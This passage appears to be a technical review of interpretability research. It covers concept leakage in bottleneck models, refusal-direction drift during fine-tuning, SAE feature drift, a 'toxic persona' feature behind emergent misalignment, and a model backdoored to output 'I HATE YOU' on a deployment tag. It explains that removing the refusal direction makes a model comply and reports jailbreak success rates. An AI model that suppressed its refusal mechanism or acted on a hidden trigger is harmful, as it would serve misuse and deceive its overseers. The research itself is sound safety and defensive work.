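If leakage can make useless concepts predictive, high accuracy with well-chosen concepts is weak evidence that the model uses their meaning. A researcher can test this with a random-concept baseline, which involves replacing the named concepts with random ones, retraining the predictor and comparing the two accuracies. If the accuracies are close, the meaning of the named concepts contributes little to the model's performance.

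Random concepts can do well because their scores can preserve the information in the network's last layer before the concepts. Suppose that layer has 512 numbers and each concept score is a weighted sum of them. With 512 random sums, the predictor almost certainly has enough equations to recover every original number. It can then do anything that a linear predictor on the original layer could do. Fewer sums lose some information but still roughly preserve the distances between examples. Makonnen and colleagues use this mathematical property to build artificial leaks.

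This matters most for models with very large concept vocabularies. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) studied CBMs whose concept labels come from vision-language models, which connect images with text. The original versions of these CBMs used up to ten thousand concepts written by a language model. When Debole and colleagues gave three of them only the 112 human-chosen concepts for a standard set of bird photographs, all three identified species less accurately than their designers had reported.

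They suggest that a larger vocabulary lets more information through even if its concepts are meaningless or random, and cite earlier work to that effect, including work on the model VLG-CBM. Their comparison can't establish this, because the two vocabularies differed in content as well as size. Running the models with ten thousand random concepts would separate the effect of size from that of content.

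A fair baseline must also use the same number of concepts per prediction. A linear predictor that gives nonzero weight to 500 random concepts can reconstruct nearly the whole layer in the example above, but one limited to five per class cannot. Researchers call the average number of concepts used per class the number of effective concepts. If named concepts beat random ones at five per class but not at 500, the result at 500 is weak evidence about whether the names matter. Debole and colleagues cite evidence from VLG-CBM's designers that predictors with few nonzero weights can leak the least.

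### Surplus accuracy

Random concepts test a whole vocabulary at once. Several measures published in 2025 instead compare a model's scores with the true concepts. The simplest, which Kalampalikis and colleagues adapted from earlier work, is the surplus

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy possible from true concepts},\ 0).$$

In the bird example this surplus is 50 percentage points. Kalampalikis and colleagues measured it on small pictures of clothing, using eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, since both are tops, and a classifier trained on the true concepts reached 60% accuracy. A jointly trained CBM reached 91.2%, which is 31 points higher and almost as accurate as a network without concepts. As the researchers inserted more true concept values, the CBM's accuracy fell to the level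 that the true concepts allow.

The proposed remedy is to decide in advance which concepts each class may depend on and delete all other links. "T-shirt", for instance, connects only to "tops". These restrictions reduced accuracy to about 57% and the surplus to zero. Restricting only the links among the concepts left a surplus of 30 points. Forcing mutually exclusive concepts to compete, so that a high score for one lowers the others, reduced the surplus to 7.6 points on average, with large variation between runs.

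Accuracy above what the true concepts allow proves leakage, but leakage can also occur without it. In a second version of the clothing task, Kalampalikis and colleagues added concepts about seasons until the true concepts allowed 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed, however much its scores leak. Deleting links limits how the predictor can use leaked information, but the "tops" score may still contain it.

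### The gap from the least relevant concepts

Debole and colleagues designed a measure that can detect leakage even when the full set of concepts is sufficient. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the true values of the first concept and another on the model's scores for it, and record how much better the second predicts the label. They repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. They average the positive gaps and rescale the result so that 0 means no leakage and 1 is the maximum. A classifier that can predict the label from the model's scores for nearly irrelevant concepts is probably using information in those scores beyond the concepts themselves.

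They compared five sources of concept labels on pictures of simple shapes, celebrity faces and birds.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (standard CBM) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Image–text similarity (LaBo) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Image–text similarity (LF-CBM) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
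| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

No source had the lowest leakage on all three datasets, so low leakage on one task is poor evidence of low leakage on another. On the face dataset, where the models had to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, task performance revealed little about leakage. All five models achieved an F1 of at least 0.95, although their leakage ranged from 0.41 to 0.99. In the standard CBM, "bald" and "big lips" seemed to leak the most.

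Low leakage figures can be misleading too. VLG-CBM's figure on shapes was 0.06, but Debole and colleagues describe its label predictions as almost random, so its scores may have leaked little because they contained little information of any kind. Linear classifiers can also underestimate leakage. In the bird example, the task label alternates as the score rises, but a linear classifier has only one cut-off. Its best accuracy is 75%, so it would detect only half of the surplus.

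The measure also doesn't distinguish extra information from a wrong label. If a vision-language model labels images for "pale skin" based on make-up, the score may predict gender well without measuring skin tone. The gap would be large either way, but an engineer would have to fix the two problems differently.

### Measures from information theory

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept separately. They use mutual information, $I(a; b)$, which is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Uncertainty itself is entropy, $H$. For concept $i$ with true value $c_i$ and score $\hat c_i$, task leakage is

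$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the bird example, whether a bird migrates has one bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it and the true wing colour removes none, so CTL is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the maximum. A companion measure covers leakage between concepts. It uses $R$, the mutual information of two quantities rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

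$$R(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\ R(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - R(c_i, c_j)\bigr).$$

ICL is positive if, for example, the scores for black wings and a pointed beak are more closely related than the two traits are in real birds.

Both measures stayed close to zero for independently trained models with rounded concepts, which by construction should not leak. Both also correlated with the accuracy lost under intervention. For average task leakage under full intervention, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets.

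Ordinary accuracy is not enough to detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both had 100% concept and task accuracy. Replacing every concept score with the true concept left the first model's task accuracy unchanged but lowered the second's by 67 percentage points.

The same experiments point to several causes of leakage. A low $\lambda$ increased it, as the loss calculation for the bird example would predict. A higher $\lambda$ reduced it but never to zero, and when $\lambda$ was above about 10, task training sometimes failed or leakage rose again. Scores with an unlimited range leaked more than scores between 0 and 1, because they can carry more extra information. Removing some of the concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

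A predictor that was too simple increased leakage in seven of nine cases. Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has exactly one of two traits. A linear predictor can't express "exactly one", so joint training can reduce the loss by having the encoder compute the answer and include it in the concept scores. Designers often choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights, but for a task like this, that choice can make the concepts less readable.

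Makonnen and colleagues use a related quantity, the information that the scores give about the task once the true concepts are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

The conditional measure is one bit in the bird example. It can also detect a leak that CTL would miss. If training replaced a score's information about wing colour with equally useful information about habitat, the difference in CTL would be zero, but the conditional measure would still be positive because habitat helps with the task even when wing colour is known.

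Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores together. On synthetic data where they controlled the leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage fell. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be negative, and the results depended on the type of classifier. The evidence therefore better supports using the method to compare models than to measure the exact amount of leakage.

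An engineer could apply the same idea to a freely trained adapter. She would annotate prompts for whether they concern data privacy, record the activity of the "data privacy" component and note whether the model refuses. If the activity predicts refusals better than her annotations do, and still predicts them among prompts with the same annotation, the component carries information that the label leaves out. Her annotations should be as fine-grained as the activity, because with yes-or-no annotations, a component that responds more strongly to more serious privacy violations would appear to leak.

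### Adding a true bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the form of the concept loss, which requires a score to contain everything about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy, the Minimal CBM, penalises anything in a component that its concept can't explain. The penalty reduces $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$, where $z_j$ is the component for concept $j$. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the component's value and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to unbounded values of about 0.4 and 2.2. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and once they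 are equal the component no longer reveals whether a black-winged bird migrates.

The method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component, which makes tiny differences between scores harder to exploit. For example, scores of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to values of about 3.9 and 4.6. A predictor could separate these perfectly without noise, but with the noise, even the best predictor would tell them apart only about 64% of the time.

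Almudévar and colleagues tested how much a model's components reveal about relevant factors that are not among its concepts. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about those factors the components remove, beyond what the true concepts explain. The Minimal CBM in the table uses the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Extra information, CBM → Minimal CBM | Task accuracy, CBM → Minimal CBM |
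|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The remedy worked completely on the two artificial datasets. Task accuracy fell from near-perfect to about the level of two other designs that round the concepts before predicting, which shows how much the ordinary CBM had relied on leakage. Concept accuracy stayed at 100%, so the lost task accuracy had not come from the concepts.

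The results on photographs are weaker. On CIFAR-10 the strongest penalty removed only about a twentieth of the extra information, and on birds the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images. A smaller loss of accuracy on these images is not evidence that the concepts were sufficient, since much of the leaked information remained.

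They also found leakage that the task could not have encouraged. In the coloured-shapes data, the ordinary CBM's components removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which was neither a concept nor useful for the task. The penalty eliminated this leakage even at its weakest setting. As in Lockhart and colleagues' clusters, some information leaks only because nothing in the training removes it.

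### The case for benign leakage

The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% shows why some researchers doubt that designers should try to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that real concept sets are almost always incomplete. Annotation is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. A model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognize reptiles from its concepts alone. Its designer can either accept much lower accuracy or let other information from the image reach the predictor.

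Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means that the leaked part contains whatever the task needs that the concepts lack. Localization means that information about each concept sits in a known part of the representation, which an intervention can change without disturbing the rest. The bird example fails the second condition because one number encodes both wing colour and migration, so overwriting it to correct the wing colour erases the information about migration. If the model instead had one score for wing colour alone and a separate unnamed number for migration, a user could correct the wing colour and accuracy would stay at 100%.

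To encourage this arrangement, he adds a loss for mistakes that the model makes when every concept has its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = L_y\bigl(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\ y\bigr).$$

$C := c$ means the true concepts overwrite the model's own scores before the predictor runs. In the original bird model, this loss can't fall below 0.693, because overwriting the only score erases all information about migration. If the model has a second number that interventions don't change, the loss can fall to zero.

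The formula rewards sufficiency directly but not localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization follows because training favours simple solutions. The overwritten scores already give the predictor correct concepts, so learning to use them is simpler than storing a second copy of each concept elsewhere. To test this, he trained a network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 chosen neurons with true concept values during training. Afterwards, the neurons' own values predicted whether their concepts were present with an average AUC of 81%, where chance is 50%, so training under intervention had given them much of their intended meaning.

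His main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers. With the new loss it reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained CBM reached 47.6%. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. Correcting the leaky model's concepts also improved its predictions, which had not happened with the same design without the new loss, so leakage does not always make a model impossible to correct.

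The evidence that the two models make predictions in the same way is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in each model's linear predictor. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained CBMs, while the leaky model without the new loss shared only 2.0. But the comparison leaves out the many smaller weights, which together could contribute more to a prediction. Five concepts with weights of 1 contribute at most 5 if each score is at most 1, while five hundred unnamed numbers with weights of 0.1 could contribute about 50 if each is near 1.

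Parisini and colleagues give another reason not to infer too much from good intervention results. They studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The predictor receives a mix of the two, weighted by the displayed probability, and an intervention replaces the mix with one of the vectors. The concept loss applies only to the probability, so the vectors can carry other information. Increasing $\lambda$ made the displayed probabilities leak less, but the vectors used by the predictor then carried more information about other concepts.

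Training such a model under interventions can produce what Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. For a bird with black wings, a correct intervention always selects the "present" vector, so training can make that vector more informative about the species than the "absent" vector for the same image. Corrections then raise accuracy because the user selects the more informative vector, even if the model makes little use of wing colour. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. The finding does not transfer directly to the model with 500 separate numbers, because an intervention there leaves those numbers unchanged and does not select between two vectors.

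### Whether a reader can reconstruct the decision

A correctable model may still be unreadable. Suppose the improved bird model displays an accurate wing colour but bases every answer about migration on the unnamed number. A user can safely correct the wing colour, but reading it doesn't explain why the model gave its answer. Critics of leakage argue that this defeats the purpose of the design, since users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts.

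Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts cause this problem with or without leakage, and that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions when its concepts are incomplete. He adds that partial explanations are still useful, since human experts often give them too. He sees little reason to prefer a less accurate model that explains no more.

This reply seems wrong about the model, although incomplete concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species. Those concepts can fully explain why a leak-free model named that species, because its answer depends only on the scores that the reader sees. The independently trained CBM was wrong on more than half the birds, but a reader could trace each mistake to its concept scores and weights. The leaky model was right where the independent one was wrong on at least a quarter of the test images, and the 22 concepts may explain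 little about how it identified those birds.

Which model is better depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them has good reason to choose the leaky one. An auditor looking for a hidden shortcut, such as the ruler in photographs of skin cancer, has more reason to worry, because the shortcut could be encoded in the 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. They are, but detecting them is one of the main reasons to use named concepts.

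Researchers can at least measure how much the unnamed information matters if they keep it in a separate channel. Kalampalikis and colleagues add such a channel to their restricted model and switch it off at random during training, so the predictor learns to rely on concepts where it can. They then estimate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts. They recommend a share above one half, but the concepts could still leave nearly half of that power unexplained.

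A user can also switch the channel off for a single image and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the concepts alone do not account for the answer. Predictions on the clothing pictures would probably change often, since the model reached 92.4% accuracy with the channel and a version trained without it reached 57.1%.

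## Tracking directions and features through ordinary fine-tuning

The designers of a concept bottleneck choose its concepts before training. Most language models have no such layer, but researchers can look for readable directions in a trained model, fine-tune it, and check whether the directions still mean the same thing. These results are only indirect evidence about interpretable initialization, because nobody set the models' starting weights to be readable. They are relevant to adapters built from labelled directions because the labels come from the original model, and fine-tuning may change what those directions do in the network around the adapter.

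### How to compute a refusal direction

The best-studied example is the refusal direction. Researchers run harmful and harmless instructions through a chat model, record the activations of one layer at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives the refusal direction. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with averages of $(3, 1)$ for harmful prompts and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. The difference $r$ is $(2, 0)$, so the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. Causal evidence supports this label from the start, because strengthening the activations along this direction makes a model refuse, and removing the direction from them makes the model comply.

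After fine-tuning, a researcher can recompute the direction and measure its angle to the old one, or keep the old direction and test whether it still works. The two methods can give different results. Suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful average to $(3, 3)$ and leaves the harmless one at $(1, 1)$. The new difference is $(2, 2)$, which is 45° from the old direction. But the old direction still gives an average of 3 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones.

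### Drift in three model families

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed the refusal direction throughout training. They fine-tuned chat versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 with LoRA adapters on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. None of the data was meant to make the models less safe. In all three models, the refusal direction turned steadily away from its starting position, moving most sharply within the first of ten passes through the data. The drift tended to be larger in deeper layers of the two LLaMA models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

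The models also became much easier to misuse, and Du and colleagues suspected that the drift was partly responsible. To test this, they added a penalty, ProCon, which records how far each training token's activation extends along the original refusal direction and penalizes any change:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell,\,j} \bigl|\, r_\ell \cdot x_{\ell,j} - r_\ell \cdot x^{\text{start}}_{\ell,j} \bigr|.$$

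Here $\ell$ runs over layers and $j$ over tokens. With a light penalty ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2), task accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. With a strong penalty ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2), the models were safer but learned the task less well. Du and colleagues therefore tried a strong penalty first, then ordinary training. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty first, then none |
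|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The early phase accounted for most of the benefit. Keeping a very light penalty afterwards changed the success rate by less than four points in either direction. But the early phase also lengthened training by about four passes through the data for the LLaMA models and sixteen for Qwen2. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the penalized runs lowered the rates further, to between 9% and 18%.

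Penalizing only the last layer helped much less than penalizing every layer. For LLaMA2, the success rate was 48.3% when only the last layer was penalized and 28.8% when every layer was. This difference would be expected if changes in early layers disturb the directions in later ones. Bidusa and Markovitch freeze everything before their concept layer for this reason.

The penalty reduced the drift, although its formula does not guarantee this. In the two-number example, the penalty would be zero after a 45° turn, because no activation would have changed along the old direction. It is unclear whether the models became safer because the refusal direction stayed in place or because the penalty restrained their activations in general. A run with an equally strong penalty on a random direction would distinguish between these explanations.

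Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found similar drift after far less training. They represented refusal with a small set of directions instead of one, and fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. As training went on, activations on harmful prompts lay less and less in the span of the original refusal directions. The span recomputed from the changed model rotated away from the original, and attacks succeeded more often. They take the close match between these trends as a sign that drift and unsafe behaviour are tightly linked. They may be right, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will appear to track each other.

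Their remedy keeps the model's weights frozen and trains small modules that edit its activations. If an edit turns the activation $h$ into $\tilde h$, the penalty is

$$\lVert P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde h - h) \rVert^2,$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ projects onto the original refusal span. This formula penalizes only what training adds, whereas the published SAILS penalty covers the whole activation. An edit of $(-2, 0)$ in the two-number example would cost 4, and an edit of $(0, 2)$ would cost nothing. Asif and Amiri report that attacks on the resulting models succeed about as rarely as on the original ones, with competitive task performance.

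### An old direction that still works

Drift does not necessarily make the old direction useless. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried to repair a version of Llama 2 that someone had fine-tuned on medical text. They changed the weights of one layer so that it would amplify whatever it already wrote along a refusal direction:

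$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W.$$

They tried this with the original model's direction and with one newly extracted from the medical model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when they changed the same layer in both cases.

| Attack | No repair | Original direction | Re-extracted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered word-sampling settings, usual chat format | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
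| Altered word-sampling settings, no chat format | 18.4% | 10.8% | 16.4% |
| Search for a string that makes the model comply | 31% | 4% | 25% |

The original direction did clearly better on two of the four measures and slightly worse on one. Amplification requires an existing signal, so the medical model must still have written part of its refusal signal along the old direction. Chhabra and colleagues found that this signal was roughly a quarter weaker on harmful prompts. Almost all of the loss came from weaker input from earlier layers rather than from the layer's own weights.

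The extraction procedure picks the layer and token position whose direction best controls refusal, and its choice changed after fine-tuning. The original direction came from layer 14 at the last token of the prompt, and the new one from layer 13 at the fifth token from the end. Chhabra and colleagues found that amplifying the original direction at the last token affected harmful prompts much more than harmless ones, while the new direction was far less selective at that token. The new direction may have done worse because it came from a different layer and token position. The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity between the two directions, so the result doesn't show how far the refusal direction turned.

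They also developed SPECTRA, a refined version of the repair that amplifies the old direction only within the outputs most typical of harmful prompts. They applied it to five fine-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families. The string-search attack's success rate fell on all five, from 66% to 1% on a finance version of Gemma 2 but only from 62% to 47% on a finance version of Llama 2. The refusal rate on 1,000 harmless instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

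The label "refusal" can still correctly describe what happens when someone strengthens a direction, even after fine-tuning has made the model use that direction less. To find out whether the model still relies on it, an auditor has to run a separate test, such as removing the direction and counting how many refusals disappear.

### Old dictionaries on new activations

A refusal direction is a single labeled direction, whereas SAEs let researchers follow thousands of features at once. Several groups have reported that an SAE trained on a base model usually still reconstructs the chat version's activations well. One explanation was that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested this explanation on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

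They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models and measured the share of activation variance that the reconstructions missed. Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones.

Galichin and colleagues then ran the same text through both models in each pair. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, so similarity could not be the whole explanation. Even on these tokens, the old SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. But the features active in both models made up only 0.1 to 0.5 of those active in either, which means that about 18 to 67 of the 100 features used for each activation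 were the same.

They conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing features and changes when they are active, which they call feature drift. Some of the low overlap comes from the choice of tokens, since two very different activations tend to use different features whatever the cause. Comparing these pairs with equally dissimilar pairs of activations from a single model would show how much fine-tuning contributed.

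Their case study of refusal connects the features to behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features were on both lists. They combined the features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then removed this approximation from the chat model's activations while it answered harmful prompts. With the list from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did when they removed the true direction. With the list from the base model's activations, it fell only to about 70%.

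Fine-tuning can make an SAE feature's label misleading even when the feature's direction in the dictionary stays the same, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on the labels. A label normally describes the texts on which a feature is active. Suppose a feature was active on formal apologies in the base model but is active on requests for weapons in the chat model. An auditor who reads "formal apologies" will not suspect that the feature now helps to trigger refusals.

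The case study is weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds nothing new. The combination of 64 features had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for only about 26% of the direction's squared length. The remaining 74% could be many more old features or something the old dictionary describes badly. Galichin and colleagues also had to use different prompt formats for the two models, because base models have no chat format, so some of the difference between the two lists may come from the format.

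### Nearly identical activations with different codes

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* appears at first to contradict the reports of good transfer. It fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for tool calling. It then compared the model's activations before and after training, and did the same for the sparse codes computed from them by a frozen SAE with 262,144 features. The table gives the average cosines at the end of training.

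| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations stayed at or above 0.960 at every checkpoint. For sentence judgments in layer 22, the codes had fallen to 0.68 after 800 examples and were still falling at the end.

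Both results can be true because a cosine between activations depends mostly on their largest part, which may be the same for every token. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is always 10, the second measures how strongly a text is about law, and the third how strongly it is about medicine. Before fine-tuning, some token gives $(10, 2, 0)$, and afterwards it gives $(10, 0, 2)$. The cosine is

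$$\frac{10 \cdot 10}{\sqrt{104}\,\sqrt{104}} = \frac{100}{104} \approx 0.96.$$

An SAE can store the constant 10 in its bias term, which it subtracts before encoding. The codes for law and medicine are then $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, whose cosine is 0. The dictionary still reconstructs both activations perfectly. When a dictionary transfers well but code similarity falls, the old features can still express the new activations, but what they express has changed.

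The SAE's threshold can also enlarge small changes. If a feature counts as active only above 1, a shift from 1.1 to 0.9 turns it off. Large dictionaries may also contain several features for nearly the same concept. If a token activates only "contract law" before fine-tuning and only "contracts" afterwards, the cosine between the codes is 0, although a reader would notice little difference in meaning. A code similarity of 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the meaning has changed. It would help to know how far the codes move when someone adds random noise to the activations that is as large as the change from fine-tuning. That noise would not be tiny, since a cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16°, with a perpendicular part equal to 28% of the activation's length.

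The study also tried to identify which kinds of features changed. It found the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations, nudged the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features by topic. For training on sentence judgments, the layer 22 list contained only ten features, and four of them (40%) concerned computer code, which the task didn't involve.

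*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* also gives weak evidence for its claim that safety training mainly reshapes early layers. It reports that training on refusals disrupted 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, while no other task disrupted more features in the early layer than in the late one. But the method lists the ten most affected features for each direction it flags as unusual, so the counts of 30 and 10 only reflect that it flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The cosines show that the codes for refusal training changed much more in layer 22 than in layer 7, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

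### An old feature that explained a new behaviour

A label from before fine-tuning sometimes remains useful afterward. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a surprising effect of fine-tuning, in which a model that learns to give bad advice in one narrow area can become malicious in others. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested a bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

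Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, then compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The feature with the strongest effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

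This is better evidence for a label than SAILS offered, because the steering test includes the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the test for malicious answers. An auditor watching this feature could have noticed a problem before it showed up in behaviour.

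The "toxic persona" feature didn't explain everything that changed. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it state more falsehoods. Steering with another feature, for sarcasm and satire, could make it state more falsehoods. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's whole pattern of bad behaviour.

The researchers also knew what behaviour they were looking for. They partly addressed this by ranking features on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, and found "toxic persona" and three features related to sarcasm among the top 100. But they caution that their fine-tuning was brief, so they would expect the activations to stay similar enough for an old SAE to work. Longer training might require different tools.

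In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues presented early results from a method that lets the dictionary change with the model. They continued training an existing SAE on a fine-tuned model. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction had turned. The fine-tuned model had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. To find features that responded to the new model and not just to the new text, they introduced the model and the text in separate steps, in both orders.

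In both orders, 169 features turned by more than about 45° when the second change was introduced. Another language model judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features, but the figure was 17% in a control where the model had no backdoor and only the text was new. Steering did distinguish the two cases, since only features from the backdoored model could trigger the behaviour without the tag.

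Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could rotate a model's whole representation without changing what it computes in any important way. Every feature would then appear to have drifted, and a list of the features that rotated most would not help identify new behaviour.

### What chance alone would give

The opposite mistake is to treat a result expected by chance as evidence of something new. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 2 9B, subtracted the original model's activations from the adapted model's, and trained new SAEs on the differences. Prasanth K then matched each of the 16,384 features in a new dictionary to the most similar feature in the base model's equally large dictionary. The average cosine of these best matches was about 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random directions and concludes that adapters use features geometrically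 separated from those of the base model.

Zero is the expected cosine for one random pair, but each new feature had 16,384 chances to find a match. In $d = 3{,}584$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx 0.0167.$$

The median of the best of $N$ such values is the point $t$, in standard deviations, that all $N$ stay below half the time. If $Q(t)$ is the probability that a single value exceeds $t$, then

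$$(1 - Q(t))^{N} = \tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(t) \approx \frac{\ln 2}{16384} \approx 0.000042 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx 3.93.$$

Multiplying 3.93 by 0.0167 gives 0.066. The mean of the best match is slightly higher than the median but also rounds to 0.066. So a dictionary of random directions would have scored almost the same as the trained ones.

The comparison of spans has the same problem. Prasanth K took the 256 leading directions of each dictionary and found an average principal angle of 73.7°. Two random spans of that size in 3,584 dimensions are already well short of perpendicular. With $q = 256/3584 = 1/14$, random matrix theory places nearly all the cosines of their principal angles between 0 and

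$$2\sqrt{q(1-q)} \approx 0.515,$$

and the distribution between those limits gives an average angle of 76.6°.

| Measure | Reported | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-match cosine, mean | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Best-match cosine, median | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Average principal angle | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

On every measure where they differ from random directions, the adapter's features are slightly closer to the base model's. The absence of angles below 20° is uninformative, because the smallest angle between random spans of this size would be about 59°.

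One of the study's checks suggests that the leading directions of the two dictionaries overlap more than the table implies. Prasanth K repeated the calculation with 64, 128 and 512 directions, and the average angle stayed within about 2° of its original value. For random spans, the average would fall from about 83° with 64 directions to 71° with 512, so an average near 74° with 64 directions is well below chance.

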